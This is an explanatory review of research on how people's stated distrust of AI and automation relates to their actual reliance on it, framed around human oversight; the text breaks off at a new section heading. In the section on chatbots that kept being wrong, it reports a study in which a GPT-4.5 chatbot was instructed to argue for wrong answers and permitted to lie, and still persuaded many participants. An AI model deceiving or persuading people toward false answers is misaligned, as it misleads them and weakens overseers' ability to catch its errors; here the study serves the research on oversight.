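# Stated distrust and actual reliance in human oversight of AI

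## What do trust, reliance and oversight mean?

Research on trust in automation examines how people come to depend on machines that do work people once did, or that advise the people who still do it. Much of the early work concerned pilots and plant operators. Newer studies look at AI systems that suggest a diagnosis or score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Many researchers in this field treat trust as an attitude towards a system, and reliance as behaviour, meaning what a person does with the system's output. A trust-reliance gap is a mismatch between the trust people report and the way they act. They may rely on a system more or less than their reported trust would suggest. The gap matters for human oversight, in which a person has the job of checking an AI system and the power to correct or stop it.

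Suppose an officer in a city's housing office must confirm or overrule an AI tool's recommendation to grant or refuse each application for support. In the staff survey she calls the tool unreliable, but in the same month she confirms 196 of its 200 recommendations. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, because of a bad past experience. The judge still bases sentences on it, either for lack of an alternative or to hand off responsibility.

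The officer's 196 confirmations do not prove that she relied on the tool. The tool may have been right every time, and she may have worked through each file and reached the same answer on her own. Her survey answer also does not show what she meant to do about the tool's faults.

### How trust leads to reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), count this among the most cited definitions in research on AI. Both conditions apply to the officer, who cannot tell beforehand which recommendations are wrong and answers for the ones she signs. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues point out in *Measurement of Trust in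 Automation* (2021) that if either uncertainty or risk is missing, certainty and control take the place of trust.

Lee and See connect the attitude to behaviour with a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The officer believes that the tool misreads the income of self-employed applicants, because she has seen it happen, and so she distrusts it. On Monday she intends to open the accounts behind every refusal. By Thursday afternoon, with sixty files left, she distrusts the tool just as much but is confirming refusals from the summary screen.

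Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their model, trust combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the system to form the intention to rely on it. A lack of time or a wrongly configured system can then keep the person from acting on that intention. Someone who distrusts a tool may therefore still rely on it, either because they decide to use it anyway or because they intend to check it but never do. Likewise, an operator who fully trusts an automatic controller may intend to switch it on but run out of time.

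Other writers place trust elsewhere in the sequence. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. The aviation psychologist Christopher Wickens, quoted by Eckhardt and colleagues, defined it the same year to include both what a pilot believes about the automation and how the pilot behaves. That definition does not fit the housing officer well, because the officer's belief and behaviour conflict. If trust were simply the behaviour, there could be no gap between trust and reliance. Treating trust as an attitude lets researchers measure how large the gap is.

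In Lee and See's account, people base their trust in a system on what it has done so far, how it works and why its designers built it. Three terms describe how well that trust fits the system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is how closely it attaches to a particular function or moment. An officer who doubts the tool only for self-employed applicants shows high specificity, which a survey question about "the tool" would miss. In the model, reliance also affects later trust, because people learn about many systems mainly by relying on them. A system that nobody trusts may therefore go unused, so its would-be users see little that could change their minds.

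Distrust is the expectation that a system may fail or mislead. Lee and See use the word for trust that falls short of what the system can do, which makes distrust an error by definition. D'Cruz uses it more broadly in *Trust and Distrust* (2020). On his account, nobody can both trust and distrust the same person on the same matter, but one can easily do neither, for instance when there is no track record. If the same holds for machines, a low score on a trust scale may reflect either suspicion or unfamiliarity.

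A person can trust an AI system in some respects and distrust it in others. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that someone who understands a system well will trust it on tasks that match its training and distrust it beyond them. They also describe distrust that has little to do with accuracy. A health insurer scores customers' risk of future illness to set premiums, and a customer distrusts the score, even though independent agencies have certified the system, because the insurer gains by overestimating the risk. An officer who said only "I don't trust it" might have a similar worry about her employer. She could then confirm the system's accurate recommendations without contradicting herself.

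### Reliance, compliance, misuse and disuse

Automation researchers often divide the behaviour as well, following Joachim Meyer's 2001 distinction between compliance, which means acting on an alarm, and reliance in a narrow sense, which means not intervening while the alarm is silent. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), certified screeners and students searched X-ray images for guns and knives, half of them with a diagnostic aid that could report "target" or "no target". Participants complied if they reported a weapon when the aid had reported one, and relied if they passed the bag when the aid had found nothing.

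The distinction matters because different errors damage the two behaviours. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, false alarms should make people less willing to comply with alarms (the "cry-wolf" effect), whereas missed targets should make them less willing to rely on silence. Someone may therefore learn to ignore a system's alarms but still take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Research on AI advice generally uses "reliance" more broadly, to mean acting on any output from a system or leaving the system to act. For example, Eckhardt and colleagues use "reliance" when a worker steps in because a warning light has come on over an overheating conveyor belt, which Meyer would call compliance.

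Misuse and disuse are terms for dependence that goes wrong. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many false alarms to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. For example, if one bag in a thousand holds a knife, and an alarm catches every knife but also goes off for one harmless bag in a hundred, it will sound about eleven times per thousand bags, and ten of those alarms will be false. Parasuraman and Riley also define abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do.

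Lee and See give examples of both errors. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the controllers' benefit. For AI advice, the corresponding terms are overreliance (accepting wrong output) and underreliance (rejecting correct output). Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output, though researchers disagree about how to score it.

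Whether relying on a system is misuse depends on whether its output is correct, not on the person's attitude. If all 196 recommendations the housing officer confirmed were correct, she has not overrelied on the tool, though her conduct may contradict what she said. A colleague who praises the tool and confirms every recommendation, including the wrong ones, is misusing it, even though the praise is consistent with the conduct.

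### Relying without trusting

Philosophers have their own reasons for separating trust from reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier considers customers of a local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They may have to keep buying there, relying on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. Someone whose trust is broken can therefore feel betrayed, while someone who merely relied has only made a prediction that turned out wrong. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

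Most philosophers still hold that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, but they disagree about what that factor is. Many of the proposed factors rule out trust in machines. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will perform. The affective account adds a belief in their good will, and the normative account adds an expectation that they will do what they ought to do. AI can satisfy only the rational account, because people can have confidence in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to it. Ryan holds that this is reliance, not trust. He adds that this is no reason to distrust AI, since a person can neither trust nor distrust it.

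There are good objections to drawing the line there. People ordinarily say that they trust their own well-kept car and distrust a neighbour's wreck, and *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, argues that a theory on which they are all mistaken should explain the mistake. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a form of trust that does apply to objects. To trust a climbing rope in this sense is to rely on it without stopping to question whether it is sound. Everett and colleagues observe that whether people treat AI systems as things to trust is a separate question from whether "trust in AI" is a conceptual error.

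The outcome of this dispute matters little for studying the gap between stated distrust and actual reliance, but it does matter that the two literatures distinguish trust from reliance differently. Baier distinguishes between grounds for depending on someone, while Lee and See distinguish an attitude, trust, from an act, reliance. The confidence that Ryan classes as reliance is close to what Lee and See call trust.

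Either way, a person can coherently rely on something they distrust. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* gives the clearest explanation. Reliance consists in action, so it responds to practical reasons, meaning whatever makes an action worthwhile, while trust does not respond to such reasons. A Friday deadline gives the housing officer a reason to accept the tool's recommendations but no reason to think them correct. In Nguyen's example, a walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to put weight on the ground and does so without trusting it, testing each step.

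### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers measure stated trust and actual reliance with different instruments. Kohn and colleagues sort the methods into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures, of which mainly the first two bear on the gap between stated distrust and reliance. In the baggage experiment, Chavaillaz and colleagues used a twelve-item questionnaire in which participants rated statements such as "The system is reliable" on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "totally agree". Taken literally, that statement is about the machine, not the person's willingness to depend on it. Everett and colleagues note that trust scales often mix such judgements of a system's qualities with direct questions such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?".

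Chavaillaz and colleagues measured behaviour with a reliance score, the share of images on which the participant passed the bag when the aid reported no target. Their compliance score measures agreement in the same way for images on which the aid reported a target. If the aid clears 100 bags and a screener passes 90 of them, the reliance score is 90 per cent. A screener who would have passed those 90 bags without help gets the same score, so it measures agreement but does not show whether the aid caused it. Studies of AI advice often use an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the system's. Some ask for the person's own answer first and compute a switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer.

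Participants in the baggage study filled in the trust questionnaire once, after inspecting 265 images, while the behavioural scores drew on every image on which the aid gave a verdict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a decision people make case by case. Someone can hold a poor general opinion of a tool and still have a decent reason to accept each recommendation.

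### Advisers, supervised systems and the sceptical reviewer

What counts as reliance depends on the person's role. In the housing office, the AI is an adviser. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, in which one party receives advice on a task, sometimes after writing down a first answer, and then makes the final decision. Nothing happens to an applicant until the officer acts. Pilots watching an autopilot and drivers in a car that steers itself have a different role, because the system acts while they supervise and step in when necessary. Doing nothing is then a form of reliance, and it looks the same from outside whether the person is watching closely or has stopped paying attention.

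A small change in procedure could move the housing tool from one role to the other. Suppose it sent each decision to the applicant after 24 hours unless the officer stopped it. Even if her opinion of the tool stayed the same, leaving a file unopened would now count as reliance, whereas before it only meant a delay. Her opportunities to learn about the tool might also change. Lee and See observe that operators can watch a controller at work only if they let it run, whereas they can look at a system that merely supplies information and still decide for themselves.

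Both roles can serve as human oversight, which the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI list among their requirements. Whoever sets up the oversight then has to judge whether the person is really checking. There is some reason to expect a sceptical reviewer to be careful. On Nguyen's account, to distrust the ground is to keep questioning and testing it, and a reviewer who treated an AI tool that way would be doing the job. But the housing officer reported her distrust in a survey, and her answer shows only that she has doubts, not whether she opened the accounts on Thursday afternoon. If her managers treat it as proof of vigilance, they may leave her errors unexamined and instead scrutinise a colleague who likes the tool and checks every file. They could also miss the opposite fault in a reviewer who reports high trust but keeps overruling correct recommendations.

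## How closely does stated trust track reliance?

The housing officer's managers could learn a lot from a staff survey if stated trust closely matched behaviour. Researchers usually test the match with a correlation coefficient, r, calculated from one trust score and one reliance score per participant. An r of 1 means that the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means that trust does not help to predict reliance, and a negative value means that more trusting people tend to rely less. The square of r is the share of the variance (roughly, the differences between people) in one score that the other accounts for, which is a quarter when r is .5.

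### The average across studies

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews experiments that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. Dependence here covers switching a system on, complying with its alarms and relying on its silence. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

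Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports an earlier version of the review, which found 14 articles with both a trust questionnaire and a direct record of behaviour. The mean correlation between trust and dependence was .15, though the chapter's discussion gives it as .13. At .15, trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in dependence. The chapter lists 25 separate correlations, from −.23 to .71. Their plain average is .145, and weighting them by number of participants raises this only to about .165.

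The highest and lowest correlations come from very small groups. The .71 comes from only six people, so its 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) is wide, from about −.24 to .97. The −.23 comes from eighteen people, with an interval from −.63 to .27. One 2020 study supplies about half the total weight when correlations are weighted by sample size. Patton also notes that one paper gave a significant correlation with reliance but no figure for a non-significant one with compliance, which may skew the average slightly.

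The average also combines behaviours into a single figure for "dependence", which may hide differences in how they relate to trust. In a 2022 study by Huegli and colleagues, all three correlations between trust and compliance were negative (−.22 to −.03), while all three between trust and reliance in the narrow sense, agreeing when the system reports nothing, were positive (.13 to .20).

Trust was a somewhat better predictor of how closely people watched a system. Patton averaged three correlations between trust and eye movements and got −.31, meaning that people with more trust in the automation tended to look at it less. This is weak evidence that sceptical overseers are more attentive, because one of the three correlations is based on only six people. But in another study, where participants could click to reveal more information before accepting the automation's suggestion, the more trusting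 participants clicked more often (r = .35).

### A test with AI advice

Most of the studies in that review concern alarms, vehicles and simulated plants. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between stated trust and reliance for AI advice. The researchers asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, participants saw a table of grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They also saw a prediction that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared these predictions beforehand, 11 right and 4 wrong, for an accuracy of 73 per cent, close to the 70 per cent that people had reached in a pre-test.

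About half the participants saw the prediction straight away. The other half first made their own choice, then saw the prediction and could change their minds. Some people in each half also saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. Nobody learned how well they had done until the end. After the last case, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire. The average score was 3.22 on a five-point scale, slightly above neutral.

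Participants agreed with the AI in 73 per cent of cases. Those who had made their own choice first switched to its answer in 35 per cent of disagreements. Trust correlated at .25 with both the agreement rate (95 per cent interval .14 to .35) and the switch rate (.09 to .39). Because the switch rate excludes coincidental agreement, the equal correlations suggest that such agreement does not explain why the link is weak.

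Some factors also changed trust but not reliance. People who thought they knew little about the subject reported lower trust in the AI, but they relied on it as much as anyone else. Among people who chose before seeing the advice, trust was slightly higher with explanations than without (3.34 against 3.20). Among those who saw the advice at once, it was slightly lower (3.09 against 3.25). Explanations had no stable effect on reliance in either group.

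The order of the steps changed reliance but not overall reported trust. Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is a popular remedy for overreliance because it should make them think for themselves, and an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found that it helped. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, however, people who chose first accepted wrong predictions significantly more often. Having already spent time on a case, they seemed more open to the AI's suggestion, even when it was wrong, rather than sticking with their first choice out of boredom. Because the result rests on four wrong predictions and an imaginary job, it is a reason to test the remedy in each setting rather than abandon it.

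Two other studies of advice found links of about the same size. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 people with a background in dermatology rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw an AI rating and could change their own. The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the AI's rating as a fraction of the gap between the two initial ratings. Trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variance in reliance, equivalent to a correlation of about .24. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants stated a decision before and after talking with an AI system. Trust in the system's competence predicted reliance with a standardised coefficient of .209, and no other dimension of trust had a significant effect. Participants' position before the conversation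 was a much stronger predictor, at .479.

### Stronger links

The link is stronger in some experiments. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had psychology students steer a simulated ship away from collisions. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to choose. After each of the 40 scenarios, the student saw a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules of navigation. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the aid was wrong in 4 of the 32 scenarios that needed a turn, and trust correlated with compliance at .45. This result adds little new evidence, because the students' data had already appeared in a 2021 paper and are among the 25 correlations that Patton averaged.

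In the second experiment, the aid was wrong in 8 of the 32 cases, and half of the 56 students also saw how confident it was in each recommendation. The correlation between trust and compliance was .59 for students who saw the confidence figure and .67 for those who didn't. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 per cent intervals are about .28 to .79 and .40 to .83. Chance might explain why .45 is higher than the .25 that Spillner and colleagues found, but it is unlikely to explain why .59 and .67 are both higher than .25. Pharmer and colleagues still describe all these correlations as relatively low. Even at .67, trust leaves 55 per cent of the variance in compliance unexplained.

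A fact-checking experiment also gives a fairly strong link, but its figures call for caution. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, and half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Trust correlated at .425 with using the verdict. The paper also reports a separate correlation for each of its three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, and all three are negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35).

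The two sets of numbers are very unlikely to both be correct. Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups differ greatly in average trust and average reliance. But Warren and colleagues found no effect of the explanations on trust, and the three groups used the AI's verdict at similar rates of 52, 58 and 54 per cent. The overall correlation should therefore be close to the average of the three, which is −.29. The paper gives that same figure for the correlation between trust and use of the underlying evidence. Most likely, the group figures describe use of evidence and were put in the wrong sentence. A later text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), repeats both sets of figures and renames the trust score "subjective reliance", so it does not resolve the conflict. The overall figure of .425 fits the paper's other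 statistics and is probably correct, but it deserves less weight than a result with no such conflict.

If that reading is right, the same experiment also supports the idea that distrust leads overseers to check an AI's claims. People with lower trust said more often that they had based their decision on the evidence, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence. But it was only one click away, and distrust may have less effect where checking takes an hour.

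### Why the results differ

None of these experiments tested why the link is strong in one task and weak in another, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Feedback is a plausible explanation. Students in the collision task saw a score after every scenario, and those who complied more scored higher (r = .62 in the first experiment). They rated their trust at the end, so some of them may have come to trust the aid because they had scored well when they complied. People in the student support task had no results to learn from. This fits a theory by Hoff and Bashir, which Patton describes, that trust and reliance are less closely related when people can't judge how much the automation is helping them or have little freedom to decide.

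How the trust question is asked also affects how closely stated trust tracks reliance. Students in the collision task rated whether they trusted the aid "to give accurate advice" and then, in the next item, reported whether they had followed its advice. Putting the items side by side may have encouraged consistent answers. Warren and colleagues used a scale that covers intentions as well as beliefs, and intentions are closer to behaviour than beliefs are in Lee and See's sequence.

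Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, show that the correlation between stated trust and reliance can depend greatly on the scale used. Participants read a description of a patient's symptoms, chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care, and could change their answer after reading AI advice. Among the 146 people whose first answer differed from the advice, following it correlated at .35 with trust in that particular advice and at −.19 with distrust of it. The correlation was .24 for general trust in the system and only .07 for a general tendency to trust technology. A survey item about "AI tools" is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will follow a given recommendation. Random error in either measure lowers a correlation, so the underlying relationships are somewhat stronger than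 these raw figures.

Other influences on reliance can obscure the effect of trust. Patton points to self-confidence, since people tend to use automation when they trust it more than themselves. Two people with the same trust score may therefore behave quite differently. Workload also matters. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators managed four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand each one over to automation. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it. They handed over some kinds of task more readily than others, and when their workload was high, they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on. With 17 people, however, a simple correlation has to reach about .48 to be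 statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a link of the size that Spillner and colleagues found.

The number of decisions in a study explains less about how well trust correlates with reliance than one might expect. Warren and colleagues found a correlation of .425 with eight claims, even though a score based on 40 scenarios should be steadier than one based on 15, and a steadier score should correlate better with trust.

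### When the system gets better or worse

All these correlations compare people with one another. Even if the correlation across people were zero, trust and reliance could still move together when the system itself changes. Patton and Wickens looked at experiments that varied the reliability of the automation. Both trust and dependence rose with reliability, but trust ratings rose about twice as much, each measured relative to the ordinary spread of its scores. For example, if better automation raised trust ratings by 0.8 standard deviations, it would raise dependence by about 0.4.

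People's opinions of a system may therefore change much more than their use of it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a qualitative synthesis of studies of AI advice, similarly found that falls in reported trust did not consistently bring matching changes in reliance. This does not prove that people change their behaviour too little, because they can reasonably trust a system less and still use it. If a system's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent, for example, it still outperforms users who manage only 70 per cent alone.

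*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an experiment with the opposite result, in which behaviour changed but trust did not. Eighty people judged whether images made of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, contained more blue or more orange. They gave an answer, saw an automated aid's answer and could then change their own. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Every ten images, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

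The switch rate drifted up in the group whose aid improved and down in the group whose aid got worse, while average trust did not change significantly in either group. The evidence for the drift is modest, because the two trends differed significantly from each other but neither was significant on its own.

People may have followed an aid's accuracy without changing their opinion of it because they never noticed how accurate it was. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people are often less sure of their wrong answers. When a poor aid disagrees, the person is often right and may have good reason to keep their answer. Someone who switched whenever they felt unsure would therefore switch more often with a better aid. If so, the changing switch rate reflects judgements about single images, while the trust rating reflects an unchanged general impression of the aid.

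Participants' trust may have stayed flat because they received no feedback, but feedback does not always make trust follow reliability. In a follow-up experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback. Their performance followed the aid's changing reliability but their trust did not, although it did depend on the aid's initial reliability.

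Researchers noticed a gap between stated trust and reliance well before the current interest in AI advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe a 2001 experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match their use of it. Wiegmann and colleagues questioned whether self-reported trust and trusting behaviour were the same thing. They measured people's beliefs about the aid's accuracy, which are only one source of trust in Lee and See's account, so some mismatch with behaviour is to be expected. Patton lists the experiment among several in which users underestimated how reliable the automation was.

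Love and colleagues also mention a study that found a strong relationship between reported and behavioural trust. Another study they mention, by Schmitt and colleagues, examined a conversational assistant and led to the phrase "trust reliance paradox". Spillner and colleagues concluded that their own results did not show such a paradox, because trust and reliance were related, though only loosely.

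### What a correlation of .25 means

Suppose 200 housing officers fill in a trust questionnaire, and their managers rank them once by trust and once by how often they accept the tool's recommendations. If the correlation between the two scores (r) is .25 and the scores are jointly normal (both follow a bell curve and any link between them is a straight line), about 42 of the 100 officers in the bottom half for trust will be in the top half for reliance. With no correlation, the number would be 50. At r = .60, it is about 30. The formula for the share is arccos(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

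| Source of the correlation | r | Share of people with below-median trust who are above the median in reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Patton, average across studies | .15 | 45% |
| Spillner and colleagues | .25 | 42% |
| Warren and colleagues | .425 | 36% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | .45 | 35% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment, confidence shown | .59 | 30% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment, confidence not shown | .67 | 27% |

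The same shares apply to the more trusting officers, so at r = .25, about 42 of those 100 will be in the bottom half for reliance. A manager who used the survey to guess which half for reliance an officer was in would be right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

A correlation between trust and reliance does not show whether the 42 distrustful officers overrely on the tool. It depends only on where people stand relative to one another, so it would be the same if everyone accepted between 10 and 20 per cent of the recommendations or between 85 and 95 per cent. In the student support experiment, agreement rates had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. With a correlation of .25, someone one standard deviation below average in trust would be expected to agree with the AI in about 70 per cent of cases, and someone one standard deviation above average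 in about 76 per cent, a difference of roughly one student in 15. The correlation also does not depend on whether the predictions people accepted were correct. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, so a distrustful person who agreed with it 11 times might have accepted every correct prediction and rejected every wrong one, or might have accepted all four wrong ones and only seven of the correct ones.

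A weak correlation is also consistent with people ignoring good advice. In 1,384 cases, participants with a dermatology background began with the wrong answer when the AI was right, and they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of them. When they began with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases. Participants who trusted the AI more took more of its correct advice but were also worse at resisting its wrong advice. Their trust scores weakly predicted how far they would move towards the AI, but not whether they would move at the right times.

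## Do people follow systems they call unreliable?

People who rank low on trust compared with other participants may still think quite well of a system, as many probably did in the student support experiment, where the average score was above neutral. A few experiments come closer to the housing officer's case, because participants saw a system fail, or rated it poorly, before deciding whether to follow it.

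The interpretation of these results depends on when people expressed doubt, because someone who has just followed bad advice may then rate the adviser as less reliable. It also depends on whether following the advice was a mistake, since a source with a poor record can still be right in a particular case.

### Chatbots that kept being wrong

The most direct evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in which people could change their answers after talking to an adviser. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It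 falls.) On average, the students got 49 per cent of the 30 questions right, about what guessing would give.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot running on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. On the first four questions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time (the helpful version), half the time (the mixed version) or never (the unhelpful version). After each conversation, the student answered again and then saw the correct answer.

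On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against the student's original answer. Of the students with the helpful chatbot, 95 per cent switched to its answer, compared with 80 per cent with the mixed one and 61 per cent (22 of 36) with the unhelpful one. Those 36 students had all just seen the chatbot argue for four wrong answers in a row.

A survey at the end asked how likely the students would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The helpful chatbot averaged 4.1 and the unhelpful one 2.5. Students also rated the unhelpful chatbot 5.6 out of 7 for how often it had said things that were wrong. Even the students who switched must have averaged below the scale's midpoint of 4 in rating how likely they were to follow it. If everyone who kept their own answer had given the lowest possible rating of 1, those who switched would have averaged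 about 3.5.

The students gave these ratings after seeing the correct answer to the fifth question, so the ratings may partly reflect how that question turned out. But their behaviour suggests that they had begun to doubt the chatbot earlier. When the unhelpful chatbot disagreed with them, 56 per cent switched in the first conversation and only 35 per cent in the fourth.

The switching rate probably rose again to 61 per cent because Jones and colleagues deliberately chose a fifth question on which each student had little confidence. Average confidence was 21 per cent, compared with 91 per cent on the first four questions. The researchers estimate how often a person would switch by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence as a fraction. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone with 21 per cent confidence about 40 per cent of the time. With the unhelpful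 chatbot, about 20 more students in every hundred therefore switched than indecision alone would explain.

Switching was a mistake for only some of these students. On the fifth question, the chatbot argued for the correct answer with about half the students, regardless of its record on earlier questions. Across all three groups, accuracy on that question was 51 per cent before the conversation and 47 per cent after it, but average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent. Students who had known they were close to guessing became fairly sure of answers that were no more accurate. Those with the unhelpful chatbot also had a good reason not to switch. When a question has only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, so a student who expected a fifth error should have kept the original answer.

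### When people are sure of the answer

The abstract of the same paper gives a lower figure than 61 per cent for how often people followed the unhelpful chatbot, 21 per cent. This figure comes from the third experiment, with 420 students, where the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer on that question. Among students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, 21 per cent switched to the unhelpful chatbot's answer and 67 per cent to the helpful one's. About 3 per cent would switch by chance, but the group was so small that the difference between 21 and 3 per cent narrowly missed statistical significance.

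So a bad record protected people much better when they were also sure of their own answer. This is a problem for human oversight, because people often consult an AI system about things they don't know. Every switch on the fifth question of this experiment was a mistake, and the students who switched most often had good reason to trust their chatbot. After four correct answers from the helpful chatbot, two thirds of them gave up an answer they knew.

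### When nobody finds out who was right

The second experiment repeated the first without showing students the correct answers. The chatbot's record then made no difference to the switch rate, which was 89 per cent for the unhelpful version and 90 per cent for the helpful one. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to see the correct answers or not. Among those who didn't see them, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded 48 per cent and the helpful one 38 per cent. Chance could easily explain that difference, so it isn't evidence that a bad record makes a chatbot more persuasive.

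Even without feedback, students in the second experiment rated the unhelpful chatbot as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7). They had also resisted many of its false claims on the first four questions, where they were mostly confident. When it disagreed with them, they switched 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the helpful chatbot, which was telling the truth. But they did not carry this resistance over to the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were aware of the chatbot's failings, but too dimly to change what they did. Alternatively, the students may have looked back on how often they had rejected its answers and concluded that it must have been wrong. Because they gave the ratings last, the ratings cannot show whether the doubts or the rejections came first.

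Many overseers are in the same position as these students. The housing officer may not learn that an application was wrongly refused until an appeal months later, and may never learn of it if the applicant doesn't appeal.

The fourth experiment compared a chatbot running on GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were US adults recruited online, and all of them saw the correct answers. They ended up agreeing with the chatbot on 83 per cent of questions and with human advisers on 65 per cent. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, the chatbot persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it, and the human advisers persuaded 50 per cent. People seem to have relied heavily on the chatbot at first and less once they saw errors. But on the final question, a chatbot that had been wrong half the time still persuaded 55 per cent, about the same as a human who had been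 right every time.

The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer on the final question of each experiment.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown | Confidence beforehand | Final advice | Helpful record | Mixed record | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | Yes | 21% | True for about half | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, chatbot | No | 23% | True for about half | 90% | 88% | 89% |
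| 3, chatbot | Yes | 95% | Always false | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, chatbot | No | 95% | Always false | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 95% | Always false | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 95% | Always false | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, chatbot | Yes | 90% | True for about half | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 90% | True for about half | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and wrong answers harmed nobody. So a student could reasonably say that they wouldn't follow the chatbot "in a real situation" and still follow its advice about a canoe in the study.

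### Radiologists and the AI label

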